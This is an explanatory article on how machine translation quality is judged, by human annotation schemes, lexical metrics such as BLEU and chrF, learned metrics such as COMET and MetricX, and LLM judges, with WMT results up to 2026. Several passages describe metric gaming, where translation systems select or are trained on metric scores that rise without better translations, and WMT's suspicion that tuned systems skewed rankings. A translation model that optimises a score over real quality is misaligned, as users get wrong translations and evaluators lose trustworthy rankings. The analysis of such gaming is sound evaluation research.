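# Judging machine translation with and without a reference, and how far the scores can be gamed

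## Translations, references and human judgement

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one language into text in another, and machine translation evaluation measures how good the results are. The oldest method is to ask people. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the scoring of translations by hand back to a 1966 report. Hand scoring is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. They use these scores to compare systems and, increasingly, to choose which translation a user sees and to train translation models. How far the scores can be trusted for these purposes depends on what goes into them.

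When a machine translates an Italian sentence into English, the Italian sentence is the source and the machine's English version is the candidate. If a trusted translation of the same sentence exists, usually one made by a human, it can serve as a reference. A reference-based metric compares the candidate with that reference. A reference-free metric uses only the source and the candidate, an approach also called quality estimation (QE).

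Much of the evidence on metrics comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. In its shared tasks, many systems translate the same unseen texts, people judge the translations, and the organisers test how closely automatic metrics agree with those judgements.

A segment is the unit of text that receives a score. In WMT's data, a segment was generally one sentence up to 2024, and at WMT (2026) it was a longer passage of several sentences. Segment-level judgement rates the translation of one segment, while system-level judgement compares translation systems overall, usually by averaging their segment scores. Suppose system A scores 90, 40 and 80 on three segments and system B scores 60, 70 and 65. A has the higher average, 70 to 65, but B's translation of the second segment is far better. The averages matter to someone deciding which system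 to license, but a program that picks one of several translations of a single sentence depends on accurate segment scores.

### How people judge translations

In direct assessment, the simplest scheme, an annotator reads the translation and scores it from 0 to 100. WMT made it the official method in 2017, and since 2022 has given annotators fuller descriptions of what the levels mean. WMT also published a standardised version of the scores, which corrects for harsh and lenient annotators. In the 2020 campaign, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), researchers and translators judged translations out of English against the source, while crowd workers judged translations into English against a human reference. Direct assessment still provides the largest stock of human scores for training metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*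 (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Some of those scores therefore measure how well one English text matches another.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator highlights each error and gives it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and a severity. A formula, not the annotator, calculates the overall score. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, a purely subjective objection adds nothing, and a segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to distinguish systems. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the total runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. Other work often flips the sign, so two major errors give −10.

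Kocmi and colleagues point out that under this formula a translation with two major errors scores −10, but if the text and its translation are both repeated, the score falls to −20 although the quality is the same. A single mistake can also count twice. In one of their examples, a system translating "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German chose the verb for entering data. The wrong verb also brought in the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans.

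Error span annotation, or ESA, is their solution to this problem. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categorising them, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The guidelines define 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most, and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. The burrata sentence got 70 despite its two marked errors. A sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard, with chard mistranslated as lard, got 17. ESA was also quicker in their test. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. ESA also doesn't need annotators trained in MQM's categories, who can cost twice as much.

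The newest variant shows annotators several translations of the same text on one screen. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English–Japanese. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. WMT adopted the three-translation version for its 2026 evaluation.

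Seventeen points out of a hundred is still a lot, and the human scores are noisy in other ways. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators redo the same work two months later, the error marks overlapped only about 30% of the time. The choice of scheme and annotators can also overturn a ranking. For English–German in 2020, WMT's own scores ranked one of three human translations last among ten entries, but professional translators using MQM ranked all three at the top.

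*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) went further, giving professional linguists as much time as they wanted and a more detailed scheme for judging English–Russian data from 2024. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and found 4.66 errors, compared with roughly half a minute and 0.65 errors in the WMT campaign. That comparison mixes the effects of better annotators and a better scheme, but a second group using ESA, as WMT did, still found 3.34 errors. Most of the difference therefore seems to depend on who judges and how carefully.

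The human reference ranked first on the linguists' overall scores but third, behind two machine systems, when Popov and colleagues counted weighted errors. Even a reference that people have reason to trust can be worse than the candidate it helps to score. A metric's measured "agreement with humans" also depends on who judged the translations and how long they spent looking at them.

### Counting shared words

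The oldest automatic metrics still in wide use are lexical: they count what the candidate and the reference have in common. BLEU, from 2002, counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Then

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

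BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the candidate's length c is at least the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate is shorter. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. System-level BLEU adds up the matches over the entire test set before computing the shares, so it is not quite an average of segment scores.

The other common lexical metric, chrF, dates from 2015 and does the same sort of counting with characters. It takes sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. P is the average share of the candidate's sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate. The two combine as

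chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β normally set to 2, which gives R, the coverage of the reference, more weight than P.

A small example shows what such counts can miss. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its task with the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" and the candidate "I don't speak Spanish", which it gives an illustrative score of 25 out of 100. The reference is "We don't speak Italian". An MQM annotator who considered both the wrong person and the wrong language to be major errors would deduct 10 points. We can add a second candidate, "None of us speaks Italian", which is a perfectly good translation. The counts below leave out final punctuation.

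| | "I don't speak Spanish" | "None of us speaks Italian" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching two-word runs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Matching three-word runs | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Matching four-word runs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| BLEU (smoothed) | 32 | 11 |
| Matching single characters | 14 of 18 | 15 of 21 |
| Matching six-character runs | 5 of 13 | 2 of 16 |
| chrF | 50 | 43 |

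Without smoothing, the BLEU formula gives both candidates zero, because it multiplies four shares together and a single zero makes the product zero. Software for scoring single segments therefore smooths the counts. The figures here use the default smoothing in sacreBLEU, the standard program, which counts the first row with no matches as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on.

Both metrics score the wrong translation higher. It keeps "don't speak" from the reference, and BLEU counts the two errors that ruin it as two unmatched words, penalising them no more than harmless synonyms. chrF comes closer to the correct ranking because it matches the "speak" in "speaks" and every letter of "Italian", but it still ranks the wrong translation first. A second reference that happened to read "None of us speaks Italian" would raise the good candidate's score to 100 on both metrics. But additional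 references cost money, and nobody can list every good translation of a sentence.

Replacing "we" with "I" and "Italian" with "Spanish" makes a convenient example. Some of these accidents cancel out over thousands of segments, but they can't on a single segment. Learned metrics such as COMET, which are neural models trained to predict human scores, are one attempt to do better.

### Doing without the reference

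The example assumed that someone had already translated the sentence properly, but often nobody has. For most of the 2025 language pairs, WMT had professional translators produce references from scratch, which means paying for every segment in every language pair. WMT (2026) cut back by encouraging translators to correct machine output instead, and by planning no human references for many pairs. Some of the references that year were "pseudo-references", which a program generates or selects. These alternatives cost less, but a corrected machine translation may well keep the wording of the system that drafted it, which would raise that system's score in any comparison that counts shared words.

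Cost aside, a translation service in live use has no reference, because if it had a trusted translation of the incoming text, it could simply deliver that one. The service must decide whether each output is good enough to send out or should go to a human first. WMT (2026) introduced a similar task, in which a program must pick out the segments that contain no errors, and barred references to reflect real use.

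References are hard to get for some languages. In 2025 the references for English to Maasai were not ready when the metrics had to run, so Lavie and colleagues tested that pair without them. The 2026 list added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Small languages also tend to be short of qualified annotators, which makes an automatic score that needs no reference more attractive but leaves fewer people to check it.

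### One score, three uses

Metrics were first used to measure translation quality. A developer translates a test set, computes the score, and reports it or compares it with last month's. If the metric is wrong, someone draws a wrong conclusion, but the translations don't change.

Metrics and other automatic judges can also be used to select translations. A system generates several candidates for the same source and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built this way. A language model produces a pool of candidates by repeated refinement, and language models then compare every pair and vote for a winner. The system has no human reference because it is translating new text. Metrics also select training examples for translation models.

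The third use is training, where the score serves as a reward. Training adjusts the translation model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not they are good translations.

Using the same metric to choose a system's translations and to rank the system can bias the ranking. In August 2025 WMT's organisers published a provisional ranking of that year's translation systems, computed with automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems (2025)* warned that it might favour systems that had already used such metrics to choose among their candidate translations, and left the official ranking to human judges. For 2026 the organisers dropped the automatic preview and planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

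Gaming a metric means raising its score without a matching rise in translation quality, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a system produces both English sentences from the example, and its developer makes it keep whichever has the higher BLEU score. On this segment the score rises from 11 to 32, but the reader now believes that one person doesn't speak Spanish.

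## How learned metrics score a translation with and without a reference

BLEU and chrF gave "I don't speak Spanish" a higher score than "None of us speaks Italian" because they only compare spelling. Learned metrics are meant to compare meaning. Their developers start with a language model already trained on text in many languages, then train it further on thousands of translations that people have scored, until its scores come close to the human ones. A reference, if there is one, gives the model extra evidence for predicting the human score.

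### COMET step by step

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the translation company Unbabel, introduced the most widely used family of learned metrics. Its encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network trained to fill in missing words in about a hundred languages. The encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Because one network handles all the languages, an Italian sentence and its English translation tend to get similar vectors, though the match is rough.

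COMET encodes the source, candidate and reference separately. Each layer of the encoder produces a vector for every token. COMET combines each token's vectors across the layers, using weights it learns in training, and then averages over the tokens. This gives one vector per text: s for the source, r for the reference and h for the candidate (also called the "hypothesis").

COMET then compares the candidate's vector with the other two, number by number. The elementwise product h ⊙ r multiplies the first number in h by the first in r, the second by the second, and so on. The absolute difference |h − r| subtracts them in the same way and drops any minus signs. COMET does the same with h and s, and puts the results end to end with h and r themselves:

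x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

For example, if h = (0.8, 0.1) and r = (0.7, 0.6), their element-wise product is (0.56, 0.06) and their absolute difference is (0.1, 0.5). The two texts are close on the first number and far apart on the second. The real vectors in the original model have 768 numbers each, so x has 4,608. A small feed-forward network turns x into a single predicted score, ŷ.

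Training reduces the mean squared error between the predictions and the human scores y over N translations:

L = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

If people gave a translation 0.25 and the model predicts 0.60, that translation contributes 0.1225 to the sum. A prediction of 0.35 would contribute only 0.01, so training corrects large errors most strongly. For the first pass through the data, Rei and colleagues adjusted only the small network, leaving the layer weights fixed. After that they adjusted the encoder too, but more slowly, to preserve what it had already learned about languages.

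The vector x contains r but not s. Rei and colleagues found that adding s improved the results for only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by an average of 0.0009 on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. They left s out because they thought the reference carries the most important information. The source still enters through h ⊙ s and |h − s|, which brought the scores closer to human judgements. Standard COMET is therefore "reference-based" in a looser sense than BLEU, which doesn't use the source.

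The same design can predict any kind of human score. In the first paper, one model learned from about 173,000 technical translations to predict how much editing each one needed, and another learned from 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM scores. A third learned to predict which of two translations people had rated higher. Later that year Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, moved to a larger encoder and trained a version on WMT's direct assessments. The current default model is descended from that version.

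### Taking the reference away

The WMT paper also contains the first reference-free COMET. Its developers removed the reference from the input and shrank the small network to fit. Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, describe the design, COMET-QE, in more detail. Every term containing r disappears, and the source vector, which the original had left out, comes in:

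x = [h; s; h ⊙ s; |h − s|]

The training objective stays the same. The metric was first trained on about 795,000 direct assessments covering 33 language pairs, then on about 27,000 English–German and Chinese–English translations with MQM scores, whose sign was flipped so that higher was better.

COMET-QE averages the source and the candidate into one vector each before it compares them. If the candidate gets a single name or number wrong, averaging over the whole sentence can hide the mistake. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by joining the candidate and the source into one sequence and encoding them together. A mechanism in the encoder called attention lets each token's vector draw on every other token, so the vector for "Spanish" in the candidate can depend directly on "italiano" in the source.

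CometKiwi calculates its score from the vector of a special token at the start of the sequence. Some versions also label each word of the candidate OK or BAD, and train on both tasks at once:

L = λₛ × ½(y − ŷ)² + λ_w × L_word

Here L_word is the penalty for wrong labels, averaged over the words, and the two λ values set the balance between scoring and labelling. If λ_w is zero, the model learns from the scores alone. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) later built on this model and raised its correlation with human scores by up to 10 points.

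A reference-free metric scores a translation without a reference, but it may well have been trained with references. Rei, Treviso and colleagues pretrained CometKiwi on 657,000 examples that included references, because these worked as extra training data, and dropped them only in the second stage. Conversely, reference-based metrics learn to predict the scores of WMT's MQM annotators, who work from the source without a reference. Both kinds of metric often predict the same human judgement from different evidence.

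### xCOMET's error spans

A translator can't tell from a single score which words to fix. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) therefore trained *xCOMET* to score a translation and mark its errors at the same time. Like CometKiwi, xCOMET encodes its texts together. It labels each piece of the candidate as OK or as a minor, major or critical error, then merges neighbouring errors into a span, which takes the most severe of their labels.

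When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times. It pairs the candidate with the source, then with the reference, then with both, and each run produces a score. It averages the label probabilities from the three runs before marking the spans. A fourth score comes from the spans, using a formula much like MQM's:

e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

ŷ_MQM = (25 − e) / 25, or 0 if e is 25 or more

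The final score is a weighted sum of all four:

ŷ = 1/9 × ŷ_source + 1/3 × ŷ_reference + 1/3 × ŷ_both + 2/9 × ŷ_MQM

If xCOMET marks one major and two minor errors, e is 7 and ŷ_MQM is 0.72. If the three runs give 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, the final score is 0.73. The source-only run has the smallest weight, one ninth, while the two runs that include the reference together have two thirds. Without a reference, only the source-only run is possible, so the name "xCOMET" covers two quite different calculations, and anyone reporting a score needs to say which one they used.

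Guerreiro and colleagues trained it in three phases, shifting the emphasis between the two tasks by changing λ in

L = (1 − λ) × L_score + λ × L_labels

The first training phase used about a million direct assessments and trained only the score. The second used 176,000 translations with MQM annotations and put almost all the weight on the labels (λ = 0.983). The third put most of the weight back on the score (λ = 0.055) and used about 25,000 translations, each marked by three annotators. Critical errors are rare in this kind of data, so the developers created some by replacing translations with unrelated sentences or repeating a short phrase up to ten times.

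### MetricX and its upside-down scale

Google's MetricX takes all the texts as one input, rather than combining them in a hand-built vector of products and differences as COMET does. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) labelled the texts "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:", and fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to output a number. Some training examples paired the candidate with only the source, some with only the reference, and some with both, so the resulting model can score a translation with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues add that a model trained this way can learn to rely less on a bad reference.

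MetricX predicts an MQM penalty from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so a program that keeps the candidate with the highest raw score will keep the translation with the worst predicted quality. Some published results flip the sign of the score to avoid this.

MetricX-24 also learned in two stages, first from direct assessments and then mainly from MQM. When the second stage used MQM alone, the model quickly got worse at languages that MQM data didn't cover. The developers therefore converted some direct assessments to the 0–25 scale and mixed them in, one for every four MQM scores.

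They also added artificial bad translations and chose the scores themselves:

| Artificial translation | Assigned score |
|---|---|
| Empty text | 25 |
| Random words in the right language | 25 |
| A fluent sentence unrelated to the source | 25 |
| A translation with a sentence, or 20–80% of its words, cut | 5–25 |
| The reference without its final punctuation | 1 |
| The reference itself | 0 |

These examples fill a gap in the human data, which comes from working translation systems that rarely produce empty translations. When the second stage used MQM data alone, without these examples, the hybrid model rated an empty translation worse than a real one only 51% of the time, even with a reference. With them, the figure was 94%. As a side effect, the examples in the last row of the table train the metric to score a candidate identical to the reference as perfect, whatever the reference's quality.

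Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a newer open model of similar size, and attached a small scoring network to it. The input now names both languages, and the country where that matters. In one of their examples, the reference translation of a Czech sentence is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and the candidate spells "draught" as "draft". The label "English (United Kingdom)" lets the model treat the American spelling as a mistake.

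The input also states which type of human score to predict, MQM or ESA. WMT had only one year of ESA data, which the developers kept for testing, so they trained on direct assessments instead, which use the same scale and have similarly distributed scores. The developers also removed the ceiling of 25, because WMT's segments had grown to whole paragraphs, which can contain more than 25 points of errors. For the competition, they converted the outputs to the ESA scale or to negative MQM, so higher was better in both cases. Scores from a downloaded MetricX model may therefore run in the opposite direction from those in the WMT results.

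### Asking a language model

An LLM judge needs no training on human scores. The user gives a general language model instructions, the source and the candidate, and asks for a verdict. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of the best-known family, GEMBA, which prompts OpenAI's GPT models. An early version requested a score in the style of direct assessment. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list the errors and their severities, then converts the list into a score. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the second version of GEMBA-MQM runs the prompt ten times and averages the results, which makes it more reliable but much more expensive. A similar method, AutoMQM, put examples of human annotations in the prompt and used Google's PaLM-2.

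Guttmann and colleagues wanted a version that a company could run on its own computers, without sending confidential text to an outside provider. They tried three open models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a score from 0 to 100, a list of errors with suggested corrections, and a corrected version of the whole translation. The answers need cleaning up because a model sometimes quotes a faulty phrase that doesn't occur in the translation, or lists one error under several severities. For Czech–German, removing such entries cut the number of errors reported by the open model Qwen3 from 44,099 to 21,871, but cut the number reported by Google's Gemini 3 Flash by only 7%.

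The prompt, the examples in it, the number of runs and the clean-up rules are part of an LLM judge, so two papers that both report "GPT-4 as a judge" may have used different metrics.

| Metric | What it needs to score | Main training data | Scale | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022 default) | Source, candidate, reference | Direct assessments | 0 to 1 | Higher |
| COMET-QE (2021) | Source, candidate | Direct assessments, then standardised MQM | No fixed limits | Higher |
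| CometKiwi (2022 release) | Source, candidate | Direct assessments | 0 to 1 | Higher |
| xCOMET | Candidate with source, reference or both | Direct assessments, MQM, artificial errors | 0 to 1 | Higher |
| MetricX-24 | Candidate with source, reference or both | Direct assessments, MQM, artificial errors | 0 to 25 | Lower |
| MetricX-25 | Source, candidate, optional reference | Direct assessments, MQM, artificial errors | 0 upwards (converted for WMT) | Lower (higher once converted) |
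| GEMBA-type judge | Source, candidate, instructions | No training on human scores; sometimes examples in the prompt | Set by the prompt, often 0 to 100 | Higher on a 0–100 scale |

### What a score means

A COMET score is a prediction of the score a human would give a translation, on whatever scale the developers used in training. A score of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that 84% of the words are right, or that 84% of readers would be satisfied. Before 2022 the developers usually used a standardised scale, which measures how far a translation lies above or below an annotator's average. Negative scores are normal on that scale, and scores can exceed 1. Unbabel acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that these raw scores have no direct interpretation, and recommends them only for ranking.

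Newer COMET models use a scale from 0 to 1. Random text scores well above 0, although Unbabel describes a score near 0 as no better than random chance and a score near 1 as high quality. When Zouhar and colleagues gave the 2022 default model fluent sentences unrelated to the source, the average scores for four translation directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. A real translation system averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Most differences that developers care about fall within a narrow band near the top of the scale.

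A translation with a serious mistake can also score high. The documentation for the official software, Unbabel's *COMET*, includes a Portuguese question about whether something can be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes. The candidate translation, "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", gets the meaning wrong. The smaller xCOMET model marks "you send it for" as a minor error and scores the sentence 0.96, so a user who took that score to mean "safe to publish" would send a customer the wrong question. A second model on the same page explains the marked error and classifies it as a mistranslation.

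Scores are also not comparable between languages. In WMT's data up to 2023, the average direct assessment score, rescaled to 0–1, was 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. The gap reflects which systems took part and who judged them, as well as how hard the languages are, and a metric trained on these scores learns it. Zouhar and colleagues showed this by removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the English–German training data and retraining COMET. The average score for the same English–German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while the English–Chinese average stayed at 0.770.

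A system that scores 0.84 into German and 0.80 into Chinese doesn't necessarily translate better into German. Averages over many languages can mislead too, because one language with an unusual range of scores can raise or lower the whole average. Zouhar and colleagues suggest reporting the number of language pairs in which one system beats the other as well. They also warn that a gain of 0.02 from a low score may not mean the same improvement as a gain of 0.02 near the top of the scale.

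COMET scores may mean very little for some languages. Unbabel lists the languages that COMET's encoder covers and calls results for any others unreliable. Maasai, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi aren't on the list, though languages like these are where a reference-free metric is most needed. MetricX-25 may do somewhat better because its base model, Gemma 3, supports more than 140 languages, compared with 101 for mT5.

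Even within one language pair, a difference between two systems' scores needs some interpretation. Unbabel's software includes a significance test, which estimates how likely a gap is to have arisen by chance. But with a large enough test set, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, including one too small for readers to notice. Zouhar and colleagues point to mt-thresholds, a separate tool that converts a difference in metric scores into an estimate of how noticeable it is to human annotators.

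### Getting the same score twice

Anyone with the same test set and settings can reproduce a BLEU score. With COMET, the same translations and the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) can still produce different scores if the surrounding software differs. Zouhar and colleagues ran one system's translations through the 2022 default checkpoint with two versions of Unbabel's package:

| Translation direction | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
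|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English–Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German–English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese–English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

Someone who compared a new result of 0.837 with an old paper's 0.796 could report a four-point improvement where none exists. For English–Chinese, the same mistake would show a false decline. The mistake is easy to make because, on Python 3.7, the usual installation command fetches the old version even when the user asks for an upgrade.

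Numerical precision can also matter. Storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory and time on a graphics card, and Zouhar and colleagues found no meaningful change in the scores. When they used 8 bits on an ordinary processor, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as people fell from 89% to 39%. This suggests that the 8-bit version they tried isn't usable for ranking systems.

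The name of the metric may not identify the model either. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination of two models entered in that year's WMT competition, one trained on direct assessments and the other on MQM scores and error labels. The default checkpoint that Unbabel distributes, wmt22-comet-da, is a single model trained only on direct assessments. People call both "COMET-22", but in the developers' tests the combination ordered 74% of system pairs correctly, while the direct-assessment model alone ordered 63% correctly. "CometKiwi" can likewise refer to WMT entries that combined several models, to the single 2022 checkpoint, or to the later releases with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.

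COMET accepts only one reference at a time, so researchers using test sets with more than one need a way to combine the scores. Some score the candidate against each reference and take the average, and others take the maximum. The WMT20 paper proposed a third method. During training, the developers randomly swapped the source and the reference so that the model could handle either text in either position. To score a candidate with two references, they ran the model on six arrangements of the texts, averaged the scores, and lowered the average when the six differed. Zouhar and colleagues compared all three methods and found that none was consistently best, so researchers need to report which one they used.

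Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 50 reported COMET scores without saying which model had produced them. They released a program, sacreCOMET, that generates a one-line record of the Python version, the COMET version, the precision and the checkpoint. A complete report would also state whether the metric used a reference and, for MetricX, whether higher or lower scores are better. For an LLM judge, it would include the exact model, the full prompt, the number of runs and the rules for cleaning up the answers. Even that may not be enough to reproduce the scores if the provider of a commercial model later changes or withdraws it.

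## Choosing a metric by its agreement with human judges

A score that anyone can reproduce may still be a poor guide to quality. To test a metric, researchers run it on translations that people have already scored and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. They can measure agreement in several ways, and a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the metric's scores rise and fall in proportion to the human scores, about 0 when there is no such pattern, and −1 when they move in opposite directions. Suppose three systems each translate an easy passage and a hard one, and both people and a metric score the results from 0 to 100:

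| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy passage, human score | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Easy passage, metric score | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Hard passage, human score | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Hard passage, metric score | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The metric ranks the translations of each passage in exactly the wrong order, so a program that used it to choose between them would pick the worst one every time. The segment-level correlation across all six translations is still 0.86, but only because one passage is easier than the other and both the metric and the judges score its translations higher.

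Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem by comparing only translations of the same source. It is the share of pairs in which the translation people prefer also gets the higher metric score, and here it is 0 out of 6. Researchers can compare whole systems in the same way, using their average scores. In this example, people rank A first and C last, but the metric ranks them in the reverse order, so its system-level accuracy is 0 out of 3.

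Ties complicate the comparison with human judges, because people often give two translations the same score, while a metric that outputs long decimals almost never does. In 2024 and 2025 WMT therefore used a tie-calibrated version of segment-level accuracy, which counts small differences between metric scores as ties and sets the cut-off at the value that gives the metric its highest accuracy. If people give two translations 80 each and the metric gives them 0.81 and 0.80, a cut-off of 0.02 makes the metric's scores a tie too, so they count as agreeing with the human scores.

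Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose people score three translations of a sentence 90, 88 and 20. One metric gives them 80, 85 and 30, and another gives them 85, 80 and 82. Both metrics order two of the three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. But the first metric only swaps the order of two good translations, while the second rates a terrible translation above a good one.

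Pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) distinguishes the two metrics. It is the Pearson correlation between the differences in human score and the differences in metric score, taken over all pairs of translations of the same source. If we count each pair in both directions, so that the order doesn't matter, the first metric gets 0.99, the second gets 0.14, and the metric in the table above gets −1.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) makes a similar correction at the system level by accounting for how certain each comparison is. For every pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value. In the version used here, the p-value is close to 0 if system A is clearly better, close to 1 if system B is clearly better, and 0.5 if neither is better. A second test gives a corresponding p-value for the metric's scores. SPA is 1 − |p_human − p_metric|, averaged over all pairs of systems.

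| Human scores | Metric scores | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better (0.02) | A clearly better (0.04) | 1 | 0.98 |
| A barely ahead (0.45) | B barely ahead (0.55) | 0 | 0.90 |
| A clearly better (0.02) | A barely ahead (0.45) | 1 | 0.57 |
| A clearly better (0.02) | B clearly better (0.98) | 0 | 0.04 |

A metric's rank can depend on how its agreement with human judges is measured. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks metrics by several measures on WMT's 2023 Japanese–English data. One version of MetricX came 22nd on correlation across all segments but 6th on PDP. The largest CometKiwi, which uses no reference, came first on both. PDP and segment-level accuracy are suited to picking the best of several translations of one sentence, while SPA is suited to choosing which system to license.

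### The WMT record up to 2025

From 2021, WMT tested metrics against MQM scores from professional annotators, and learned metrics clearly outperformed lexical ones. The organisers titled their 2022 findings "Stop Using BLEU". By 2024 a learned metric, CometKiwi, could outperform the lexical ones without using the reference. Averaged over system- and segment-level tests, it scored 0.640, compared with 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

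The 2025 results were very different. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics and LLM judges, most of them on all 14 language pairs that had references. They chose texts that were hard to translate, with much longer segments than before. The table shows some of the results, with SPA at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level. YiSi-1 compares the candidate with the reference using a language model's word vectors, and TASER is a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

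| Metric | Uses a reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without reference | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 as judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
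| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only baseline | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The baseline in the last row predicts quality from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. It can't distinguish one system from another, and its SPA is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. CometKiwi's system-level result was barely better. At the segment level, the baseline gets credit only when people scored two translations equally.

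LLM judges were the best at ranking systems, but most did badly on single segments. Averaging over hundreds of segments hides many individual mistakes. Another likely reason is that a language model asked for a score from 0 to 100 tends to give round numbers, so many translations get the same score, and tie calibration can add ties but can't break them. GEMBA-v2 fits this explanation. It averages ten runs, which gives finer scores, and it did better on segments than GPT-4.1 (0.533 against 0.489) despite using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

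It is harder to explain why YiSi-1 and chrF did so well. Lavie and colleagues mention the harder texts, the longer and fewer segments, and the wider range of languages as possible reasons, without settling on any. They also suspected that some translation systems had been tuned to score well on COMET-like metrics, so they repeated the system-level test without those systems. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF barely changed, which closed most of the gap between them. CometKiwi reached only 0.551, so tuning doesn't explain much of its poor result.

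### WMT26: reference-free judges in front

In 2026 LLM judges also led at the segment level. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints part of the main results table from the WMT26 organisers' findings, with scores averaged over the eight language directions that WMT asked participants to prioritise.

| Metric | Uses a reference? | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
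| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Gemini and GPT, which used no reference, beat COMET-22 and chrF by a wide margin on segments and by a smaller one on systems. The difference between Gemini and GPT is too small to matter. CometKiwi-22 came last on both measures.

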